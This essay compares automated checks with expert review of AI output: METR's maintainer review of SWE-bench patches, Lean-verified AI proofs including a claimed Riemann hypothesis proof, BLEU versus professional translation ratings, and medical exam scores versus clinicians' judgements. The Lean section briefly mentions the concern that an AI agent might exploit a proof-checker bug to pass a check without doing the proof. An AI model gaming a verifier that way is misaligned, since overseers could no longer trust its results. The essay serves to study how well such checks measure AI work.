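The same patch can be both tested and reviewed by experts, and METR has compared the results in two studies. In the first, reviewers would not have merged any of the AI agent's pull requests without further work, even the four that had passed the tests. In the second, larger study, maintainers accepted about two in five of the AI-written patches that had passed. But they also rejected nearly a third of the human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before, so some of the disagreement with the tests comes from the reviewers.

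### Eighteen tasks from two projects

METR published the first study in August 2025 to help explain why, in an earlier trial, experienced open-source developers had taken longer to finish their tasks when they used AI tools. The result was surprising because METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. One possible explanation was that automated tests did not measure much of the work a developer has to do before a project will accept a change.

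METR took 18 tasks from that trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a large library of JavaScript functions, and three from Hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The projects' developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours per task, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted all 18. It could search the project for context but couldn't see the tests, which the original programmers had written for their own solutions. METR discarded runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

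The agent passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed one randomly chosen pull request for each of 15 tasks, but ran out of time for the other three. They counted a pull request as ready to merge only if it had none of the five kinds of fault they looked for.

| Fault | Pull requests that failed the tests (11) | Pull requests that passed the tests (4) |
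|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Inadequate tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every pull request had at least three of these faults. But only four of the 15 had passed the tests, which is very little evidence about passing code in general. Even if half of all passing pull requests were ready to merge, a sample of four would include none that were ready about one time in 16.

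The reviewers also estimated how long a person would need to make each pull request ready to merge. The average was 42 minutes overall and 26 minutes for the four that passed, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed. So the tests did help identify the better drafts. The estimates are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code.

Even 42 minutes of repairs is much less than the 78 minutes the developers had needed on average, so repairs alone can't explain why AI slowed them down. For that, prompting the AI, waiting for it and reading its code would have to take more than the remaining 36 minutes. The slowdown may also be out of date. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) put it at 20% for early 2025 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, but they consider their follow-up experiment unreliable, mainly because more developers refused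 to take part if they might have to work without AI.

### Slicing text by visible characters

One of the stdlib-js tasks was to write `sliceGraphemeClusters`, a function that extracts part of a text by counting visible characters, which programmers call grapheme clusters. JavaScript's built-in function instead counts the units in which the computer stores text, and a single visible character can occupy several. An emoji of a family of four takes up 11 units, so the built-in function can cut it apart.

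The function takes a text, a start position and an end position. Positions count from zero, and the result stops just before the end position. The human-written tests made 26 checks on ten kinds of input, including these:

- Slicing "hello" from 0 to 3 must give "hel".
- Slicing a tulip, a pizza and a pointing hand from 1 to 2 must give the whole pizza.
- Negative positions count back from the end, so slicing "hello" from −5 to −2 must also give "hel".
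- An end position beyond the text must have the same effect as the end of the text, so slicing "hello" from 0 to 10 must give "hello".

The human programmer's version counts the visible characters with the library's existing `numGraphemeClusters` function and uses the count to convert negative positions into ordinary ones. It then moves through the text one visible character at a time, copies those in the requested range, and stops at the end position.

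The agent's version first checks that it has received a text and two whole numbers, then calls a new helper function that lists every boundary between visible characters. The number of characters is the number of boundaries plus one. It then converts any negative positions, looks up where the requested piece begins and ends, and cuts that piece out in one step.

This version passed the tests, and METR's reviewers judged it functionally identical to the human one. They considered the tests thorough enough to be strong evidence that it was correct. But they found all four of the other kinds of fault in the pull request. The code was longer than necessary, repeated work that `numGraphemeClusters` already did, and checked its inputs unnecessarily. (It also tests whether the number of characters is zero, although that number is always at least one.) The agent's own tests, documentation and formatting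 were below the project's standard. The reviewers thought a person could fix everything in 15 minutes.

Someone using the function would not notice any of this, but the library's maintainers would, because improving `numGraphemeClusters` later would not improve the agent's separate version of the same calculation.

A patch that fails its tests can also need less repair than one that works. On a Hypothesis task, the agent added support for type aliases, which are alternative names for data types in Python. The patch ignored any special rules users had registered for an alias, so it failed two of the five groups of tests. The reviewers estimated that it needed 20 minutes of repair. They estimated 30 minutes for another stdlib-js pull request whose core function worked, because its tests, documentation and formatting were inadequate.

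### Four maintainers review SWE-bench patches

In March 2026 METR published a much stronger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. This time the reviewers were four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

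The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models: three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.7 and 4.5), Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests, and the other 31 came from METR's small separate check for good work that the tests had rejected. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which METR had selected at random. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but METR didn't tell them which ones.

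The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, using private copies of each project from before the fix. They received patches for the same issue in separate batches, and METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient when they saw an issue again. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had progressed towards being ready to merge. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any.

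### Adjusting for a human baseline

The maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 human fixes (about 68%), although their projects had merged all 47. On average, they rated the human fixes as 90% of the way to being ready, so many of the rejections were probably over details on which maintainers differ. If maintainers reject this much good human work, a raw acceptance rate makes AI work look worse than it is.

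METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. In its example, maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, so the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. A score of 100% would mean that maintainers accepted the model's patches as often as the human fixes. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human fixes pass the tests.

Averaged over the five models, the test score was 34.9 percentage points higher than the raw acceptance rate and 24.2 points higher than the adjusted one. Both rates cover all of a model's patches, and METR counted those that failed the tests as rejected. (Faulty tests make this slightly unfair to the models, but a correction based on the 31 failed patches gave similar results.)

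The two gaps also reveal roughly how many of the passing patches the maintainers accepted. If s is the average test score and m is the average raw acceptance rate, then

s − m = 34.9

s − m/0.68 = 24.2

which gives an m of about 23% and an s of about 58%. The maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed, or 58% after the adjustment. METR's summary gives the share they would reject, even after adjusting, as "roughly half", while this calculation puts it at about 42%.

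Dividing by 68% assumes that the maintainers would reject equally good AI work as often as they rejected the human fixes. Some of those fixes are years old, and the maintainers may have rejected them because standards have since risen. The maintainers may also have recognised fixes already in their projects, which would make the baseline too high and the models' adjusted scores too low.

The adjustment also assumes that maintainers never accept unacceptable patches. Suppose they accept 10% of them. By the error formula for graders, a raw acceptance rate of 34% would mean that (34 − 10)/(68 − 10), or 41%, of the patches were really acceptable, rather than 50%.

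The baseline comes from only 47 human fixes, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty, which could put the adjusted score in its example anywhere from 43% to 63%. Even a baseline of 54% would leave a gap of about 15 points between the tests and the maintainers, so an unlucky sample of human fixes probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

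METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as successful if it passed the tests and the maintainer judged it more than 80% ready. About 85% of the human fixes reached the 80% mark. The models' test scores were still 23.8 points higher than their scores on this standard, before any adjustment. Many of the patches that passed the tests evidently needed more than minor changes.

### Bugs and bad style

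The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. In the first two cases, the patch had a bug that the tests should ideally have caught. Low quality includes problems such as verbose code and ignoring the project's conventions, which SWE-bench's tests don't try to measure. Each reason accounted for some of the rejections, so taste alone doesn't explain the gap between the test results and the maintainers' decisions.

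The reasons patches failed varied from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't fix the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models passed them and failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality.

Models with similar test results can write code of different quality. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches in the sample, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 4 and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the maintainers found its code substantially worse in quality than the Claude models'.

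Some of the maintainers' objections could become tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) builds a suite by turning comments from real code reviews into requirements that a program can check. In one example, a patch has to leave certain extra fields out of a program's output. An ordinary test checks that the fields are gone, and a second test checks that software written for the old output format still works. A patch can pass the first and fail the second. It would be much harder to write a test for readability than for compatibility.

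The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, its larger gap may reflect that person's standards as much as the project's.

### Weak evidence of a growing gap

The models' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their test scores. The standard error was 5.5 points, so a difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if there were no real difference. When METR repeated the analysis with only models that had been the best available at release, which excluded only GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. On scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test scores.

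The gap between test scores and acceptance rates could grow even if passing code got no worse. Suppose maintainers always accept 58% of passing patches, after adjustment. A model with a test score of 40% then has an acceptance rate of 23%, a gap of 17 points. At a test score of 80%, the acceptance rate is 46% and the gap doubles to 34 points.

METR also expressed the results as time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. These figures are rough because SWE-bench gives only broad ranges for task length, such as 15 minutes to an hour.

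The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes Joel Becker, one of the researchers, who is more optimistic. He argues that even a tenfold gap closes quickly if AI capabilities double every three to six months. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is overstated about sevenfold, a gap that would take between 8 and 17 months to close at that rate. This would be reassuring if models were getting better at meeting maintainers' standards as fast as at passing tests, but five models are too few to establish that.

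### One attempt and no feedback

The agents in both studies submitted their work once, whereas human contributors usually revise theirs in response to a maintainer's comments before the project merges it. Many of the faults, such as failing to reuse an existing function, seem easy to fix on request. METR says it isn't claiming that the results show a limit on what the models can do, and it expects better instructions could solve many of the problems. It suggests comparing how long people and agents take to produce a finished patch, including time for revisions, which would be a fairer test of usefulness.

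In the August study, METR told the agent to run any style checks the project provided, but 11 of the 15 pull requests still had formatting, style-check or typing problems. The instructions didn't mention documentation, so adding a line about it might have prevented some of the documentation faults.

The March reviewers also couldn't run the tests or automatic style checks that maintainers normally rely on, because METR had no way to keep these working on such old versions of the projects. METR told them that the patches had passed tests, which may have made them more trusting, but some may have rejected patches they would have accepted after running the code. Reviewers lacked the same tools when judging the human fixes, so the baseline adjustment should remove part of the effect.

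All five projects in the two studies are well established and have strict quality standards because many people work on the code. A company that needs a script for one afternoon may care only that it works. Human solutions to the August tasks changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in March. The August reviewers also counted inadequate tests as a fault, which alone would have disqualified all four passing pull requests. These two differences probably help explain why the August reviewers found nothing ready to merge, while the March maintainers accepted 39% of passing patches.

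The March study shows that a SWE-bench score is a poor estimate of how many issues an agent could resolve to a maintainer's satisfaction on the first try. An agent that used one of the study's models and scored 60% would probably have produced acceptable work well under half the time.

### Models released in 2026

The newest model in either study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated METR's blind review with models released in 2026. METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research updates, had no such study as of mid-November, so the share of current models' passing code that maintainers would reject is unknown.

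Merge rates on GitHub don't reliably measure expert approval, because so many people merge their own work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) examined 2,019 pull requests made with the coding tool Claude Code and found that 95% were merged by the person who opened them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The typical pull request took under half an hour to merge, whichever model had written it. Merged code can also be faulty, as Qi and colleagues found with performance fixes. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) found that the odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' merged pull requests as for humans'.

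Some maintainers have seen AI contributions improve. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, estimates that about 80% of its pull requests involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that over the past year AI fixes have gone from wrong or superficial to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark". This is one person's experience with one project, and many contributors presumably checked or revised the AI's work before submitting it.

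The closest thing to a repetition is FrontierCode, a suite of coding tasks from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and listed the criteria a patch would have to meet before they would merge it. Programs check some of these criteria and an AI judge checks others (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Other patches earn points for meeting the remaining criteria.

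One task asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of multi-line warnings but sent the other lines directly to the screen's error output. The user sees the same text either way. The patch still fails the maintainer's criteria, because if someone later changed the function to write warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. A test of the program's current output could not detect this.

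On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version from October, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Since no patch can earn more than 100%, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's patches must have met every essential requirement. On tasks chosen to be difficult, the best models of late 2026 can therefore often satisfy criteria that maintainers wrote.

FrontierCode doesn't show whether maintainers would accept these patches if they read them without knowing their source. Its scores combine correctness with quality, so they can't be compared with METR's 39%. They also lack a human baseline, which makes it hard to tell how far a model scoring 45.5% is behind human contributors. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because reviews kept finding overlooked cases in the originals. Many of the merged human changes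 might therefore have lost points or scored zero on the same criteria.

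## Do the two methods disagree in mathematics, translation and medicine?

In early 2025, the results of exact checks and expert judgement differed even more in mathematics than METR later found in code. The best models got most answers right on the AIME, an American competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark them. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested such models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. Experienced former competitors marked each proof out of seven. Six models averaged under 5% of the marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers added soon afterwards, got about 25%.

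Olympiad problems are harder than the AIME's, which explains part of the gap. But the graders also found faults that final-answer scoring would have missed. Models often worked out a few small cases, noticed a pattern and asserted that it always held. A pattern can hold for many cases and then fail. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A program that compares only final answers gives full marks when a guessed pattern happens to be right.

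Language models could not replace the human graders. When Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mark the same proofs, the two models gave up to 20 times as many marks as the humans did.

AI's proofs soon improved. In July 2025 the International Mathematical Olympiad's own graders gave a version of Google's Gemini 35 of the 42 points. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the proof language Lean, notes that OpenAI has since retracted three of them because of a sign error. Few experts have time to read hundreds of research papers as closely as examiners read olympiad scripts. Lean can check the whole argument exactly, instead of just the answer.

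### What Lean certifies

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step of a formal proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in Mathlib, a shared library that authors can build on. Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 person-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

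Even with the kernel, people still have to check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but uses natural numbers instead of positive ones. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

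This slip is fairly harmless, because a false statement has no proof and someone would eventually wonder why nobody had found one. A slip that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. Suppose the author tried to exclude zero but typed a < 0 instead of a > 0. No natural number is below zero, so the theorem would apply to no numbers, and a proof of a line or two would pass. The result would be a false pass, as when an empty program passes a software test.

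A Lean expert can check a two-line statement at a glance, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. According to Xena, the formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet have. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, presumably because a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false. That is decent evidence, but far from the certainty people associate with a formal proof.

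The code may also prove something other than the main result of the paper it accompanies. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that didn't state the main theorem. One of these papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who assumed it did would have been wrong in these cases.

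Finally, the kernel is software and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in the number of bugs found during 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to. The usual protection is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people, because the checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

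### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that it gives the tightest possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, nearly seven times the length of Mathlib, with a four-page note and no paper.

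A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Nobody had read all 17 million lines, and the verification did not require anyone to do so.

The statement was the part that required human judgement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year earlier, and specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Volunteers put this statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Sutherland (2026) found, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, that the copy of Mathlib used in the check matched the official one byte for byte. This ruled out a doctored definition, which could have changed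 the statement's meaning without changing its wording.

Programs did the remaining checks. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because anyone writing Lean can add an axiom, and could in principle assume the result to be proved. A second, independently written kernel then accepted all 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. The communities ran their checks on an exported copy of the proof that could not execute any code, in case the original files contained malicious code.

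On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It also passed every check, including six different kernels, so the exact check gives the two versions identical scores. Mathematicians would prefer the shorter one, and Alpöge would probably agree. In *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) quotes a post in which Alpöge admitted to deliberately aiming for length and added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

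A mathematician doesn't learn why the hypothesis is true by reading 76,000 lines of code. Rubinstein has begun a guide in ordinary mathematical language, with help from three AI systems. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims. It doesn't prove any of them outright, although the Lean proof has no gaps.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) treats truth and understanding as separate achievements. The institute offers $1 million for a solution to the problem. In its statement of 4 December, it calls the formally verified proof "a moment of enormous historic significance" but expects an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". Lean has established that the proof is correct, but the principles behind the prize rules also cover the broad acceptance that comes from understanding,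 which only mathematicians can supply.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and would reserve the word "proof" for what people can share, follow and learn from. This definition seems less useful, because a mathematician who needs the Riemann hypothesis as a step in another argument can now rely on it, and calling the Lean code something other than a proof obscures that.

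Human experts can come to understand a proof found by AI. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), published a month before Alpöge's announcement, concerns an AI proof of a weaker result about the same function. Experts had already worked through that proof, and a mathematician called its implications "staggering".

### The Fields medallists' objection

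In September 2026, before either of these results became news, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration about AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. Tao (2026) published the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could do harm.

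Their argument is about validity. For centuries, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign that someone had found a new idea, because nobody could solve one without a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea until it was fit for a textbook. The declaration argues that companies now rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new methods or cite the earlier work behind them, so a solved problem is much weaker evidence that anyone understands more than before.

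Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign the letter, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis. But in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he objects to treating understanding as everyone's main goal. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, and others want to understand so that they can solve problems. Gowers thinks both temperaments have been good for the subject and doesn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, including himself, that theirs is wrong. Yet his own story supports part of the medallists' case. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed. An exact check would have given him zero, but in trying he discovered difference sequences, which he later understood much better than he would have from lessons alone.

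*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains two more replies. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that building on machine-checked results would extend an existing habit, since mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood and some human proofs are already too long for one person to absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results but points out that universities have spent decades rewarding publication counts. He writes that it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

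Nguyen's reply mainly gives a reason to care less about understanding, and Doğan's gives a reason to admit that the old measures were poor too. Neither gives much reason to think that a count of solved problems measures understanding. Even enthusiasts for formal proof see a danger in chasing volume. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) consider AI "remarkably good at proving theorems" but expect lasting damage if people rush to put the whole subject into code and do it badly.

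### Translation and BLEU

Translation has no equivalent of the Lean kernel, because no set of rules can derive a good English sentence from a German one. The best-known exact check, BLEU, measures how closely a translation resembles one that a person wrote. Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced it in 2002, and Chen and colleagues found it misleading for code.

A program counts how many of the single words in the translation also appear in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. This gives four fractions, p₁ to p₄. The score is

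BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for short translations. It equals 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the translation in words. Without it, a system could score well by translating only the words most likely to match the reference. A word also counts no more often than it occurs in the reference, so extra repetitions of "the" don't raise the score.

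Suppose the factory's supplier is German, and the reference translation of the notice clause is "The customer must give notice by 31 January". One system writes "The customer must give notice *after* 31 January". A director who relied on this translation would miss the deadline. It matches 7 of 8 single words, 5 of 7 pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 2 of 5 runs of four. The product of these fractions is 1/8, and its fourth root gives a score of 0.59. Another system writes "By 31 January the customer must have given notice", which means the same as the reference but shares no run of four words with it, so p₄ is 0 and the whole score is 0.

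BLEU's designers intended it for whole test sets. The program adds up the matches across all sentences before calculating the fractions, so one sentence can't reduce the total to zero. Over thousands of sentences, a good system usually shares more phrases with the reference translations than a bad one, so BLEU worked tolerably when systems differed a lot. It is much less useful for comparing good systems, which may differ only in a few serious errors or in choosing better words than the reference.

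### Professional translators mark the errors

Cheap human ratings also had problems. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-evaluated leading English to German and Chinese to English systems from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual comparison of machine translation systems. Professional translators who could see the whole document marked errors by severity, with penalties from 0.1 points for a minor punctuation error to 25 for a passage too garbled to count as a translation.

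The new ranking differed substantially from WMT's, which was based on crowd workers' overall scores for each translation. The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine system in both language pairs, whereas the crowd workers had ranked some machine systems above human translations. For English to German, the best human translation lost less than one point per segment, and the best machine system lost about two.

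This result provided a better standard for judging automatic measures, though it isn't direct evidence against BLEU because it compares two kinds of human judgement. Freitag and colleagues found that some newer measures, which use neural networks to compare meaning instead of counting shared phrases, agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did. The 2022 report on WMT's comparison of such measures had "Stop Using BLEU" in its title.

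The newer measures can become unreliable once developers optimise for them. In August 2025 WMT's organisers published a preliminary ranking based on automatic scores. By Tencent's count, its system came first in 30 of 31 language pairs. The organisers warned that their ranking might favour systems that generate several translations and use an automatic measure to pick one. The translation that scores best isn't always the one a translator would choose.

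WMT's official results for 2025 replaced that ranking with human evaluation for about half of the language pairs. Professional annotators marked the spans that contained errors and rated how serious each error was. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. The organisers had chosen harder texts because the leading systems had become difficult to tell apart on easy ones.

### Medical exams and doctors' ratings

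Medical exams are easy to score because each question has a listed answer. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's exam score was a good indicator of the quality of its advice. Google's Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, over 17 percentage points above the previous record. Flan-PaLM then answered health questions from the public, and clinicians rated its answers alongside answers by other clinicians.

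Only 61.9% of the model's answers agreed with the scientific consensus, compared with about 93% of the clinicians'. The raters thought 29.7% of the model's answers could lead to harm. Singhal and colleagues then adapted the model using a few example answers that clinicians had helped prepare, and called the new version Med-PaLM. Agreement with the consensus rose to 92.6%, and the share of potentially harmful answers fell to about 6%, roughly the same as for the clinicians.

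The examples probably taught the model how to use what it already knew in a written reply, since a few examples can't have taught it much medicine. Multiple-choice questions don't test that ability, so the record exam score was compatible with both dangerous and fairly good advice.

One rating, the share of answers with incorrect or inappropriate content, did not improve. It was 16.1% before the change and 18.7% after it, compared with 1.4% for clinicians. Expert judgement, like an exact check, covers only the qualities being tested, so an evaluation limited to scientific consensus would have suggested that Med-PaLM had caught up with clinicians.

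Exam scores and physicians' ratings both improved with the successor, Med-PaLM 2. It scored 86.5% on the exam questions, and physicians comparing answers to 1,066 consumer questions preferred its answers to other physicians' on eight of nine criteria. The exception was again the criterion for inaccurate or irrelevant material. Two models from one company are too few to show how closely exam scores and ratings are related, and both are now old. Newer test suites such as HealthBench score the written answers directly.

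### What a matching diagnosis measures

Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes the company's October 2026 study in *Science*, which resembles clinical work more than an exam does. An AI system called MAI-DxO and generalist physicians each worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

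Matching the reference diagnosis shows that the system could gather the relevant facts and identify the disease. An exam question usually supplies the facts, so this test measures more than an exam does. The comparison isn't quite an exact check, because a disease can have several names and a diagnosis can be more or less specific. In Microsoft's 2025 preprint on the method, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an AI judge used criteria from physicians to compare each diagnosis with the reference.

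Checking the diagnosis for a match doesn't show whether the system would have chosen the right treatment, explained the illness clearly or noticed that the patient was too frightened to agree to a test. It also counts all wrong diagnoses equally, even though mistaking a heart attack for indigestion can kill the patient and mistaking one viral infection for another may not change the treatment.

The choice of cases also limits what a test can measure. The 2025 preprint acknowledges that the journal's cases include no healthy patients, so they can't show how often a system raises false alarms. Suppose a system recognises a rare disease in 83% of the people who have it, but also suspects it in 5% of those who don't. Among 10,000 patients, ten of whom have the disease, it would find about eight of the ten and wrongly suspect the disease in about 500 others. It would still score 83% on a test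 made up entirely of confirmed cases. The emergency cases in the *Science* study are more typical, but any benchmark of confirmed diagnoses would have the same limitation.

A system that does well by itself may also do badly when a member of the public types in the symptoms. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. The models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but testing a model's diagnoses without users can't reveal this problem in old or new models.

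### When the two methods agree

Exact checks and experts can agree in a field with many right answers if a fixed rule can identify good work in whatever form it takes. A theorem can have many valid proofs, and a sentence can have many good translations. Lean can accept a proof unlike any that a mathematician has seen, because its kernel tests each step against the rules of logic. But BLEU penalises an unexpected translation, even a good one, because it measures only resemblance to the reference.

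The purpose of the work matters just as much. Someone who wants to use the Riemann hypothesis in another proof only needs it to be true, and no expert would dispute the kernel's result on that, but someone who wants to learn from the proof has to ask a mathematician. Similarly, a patient needs much more than the right diagnosis.

A check that tests only part of what experts care about can still agree with them if doing well on that part usually goes with doing well on the rest. A student who gets the right answers on the AIME can generally explain the reasoning, and a doctor who names the right disease has usually been trained to treat it. These associations come from experience with people, and they can fail for an AI system trained mainly on what a program can score. They can also weaken from one generation of systems to the next, as BLEU's usefulness did when translations improved. Good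 agreement between a check and experts on last year's models is therefore only weak evidence that they will agree on this year's.

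## How can quality be measured apart from correctness?

Mathematicians complain about verified proofs that teach them little, and maintainers reject patches that pass every test. The work may be correct in both cases, so a better check of correctness wouldn't resolve these objections. They are about quality, which is harder to measure because it depends on who will use the work and for what purpose.

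Correctness is judged against a specification, and quality against a purpose and a user. Once people have settled the specification, a piece of work usually either meets it or doesn't, whoever is reading. But the same summary can serve the factory director well and the company's lawyer badly, because the director wants plain English and the lawyer prefers clause numbers and exact definitions. Quality also comes in degrees and has several dimensions, which needn't improve together. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since correctness can also be partial, as when a program meets 46 of 50 requirements. A manager can also turn quality into a yes or no by asking whether the work is good enough to send, but still has to decide what counts as good enough.

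### Is quality just correctness with a longer specification?

An engineer might object that quality is just correctness measured against a more complete specification. On this view, everything the lawyer dislikes about a summary is a failure to meet a requirement that the director forgot to state.

Some parts of quality can be checked exactly. A program can check style rules, such as how programmers name variables or how long a line may be. Speed is also easy to specify, for example as a reply within 200 milliseconds on a particular computer. SWE-Gate similarly turns reviewers' comments about compatibility into tests.

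Writing a requirement down doesn't provide a way to check it. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model's instructions included detailed constraints and acceptance criteria for qualities such as maintainability. To measure whether the code met them, the researchers used the density of warnings from static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it.

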